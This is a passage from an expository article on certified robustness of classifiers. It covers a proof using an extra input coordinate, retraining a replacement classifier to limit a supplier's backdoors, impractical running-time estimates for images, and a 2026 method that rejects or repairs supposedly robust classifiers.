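Moving the input some distance can then raise $Q$ no more than raising $a$ by the same amount would. So $Q(y, 0)$ lies between $Q(x, -r)$ and $Q(x, r)$ for every input $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed this use of an extra coordinate. The algorithm enforces the constraint only approximately, and the proof allows for a small set of inputs where the constraint fails. Here the gradient does yield a certificate, because the constraint applies across the whole space and not only at the picture.

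The method also limits backdoors without detecting them. Someone who distrusts a classifier can use that classifier to label fresh random inputs, then train a replacement on those labels. Changes shorter than $r$ can alter the replacement's answer for only a small share of inputs, whatever the supplier did to the original classifier.

None of this is practical for images yet. Even in the favourable case where $Kr$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, the running time is roughly $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$ for $d$ inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. With 3,072 inputs, $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $10^{349}$ steps. Photographs are not normally distributed either. Lange and colleagues describe another 2026 method that makes no assumption about the data and either rejects a supposedly robust classifier or repairs it. Its guaranteed radius is smaller than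 the promised one by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and its inventors prove that a reduction of nearly that size is unavoidable.
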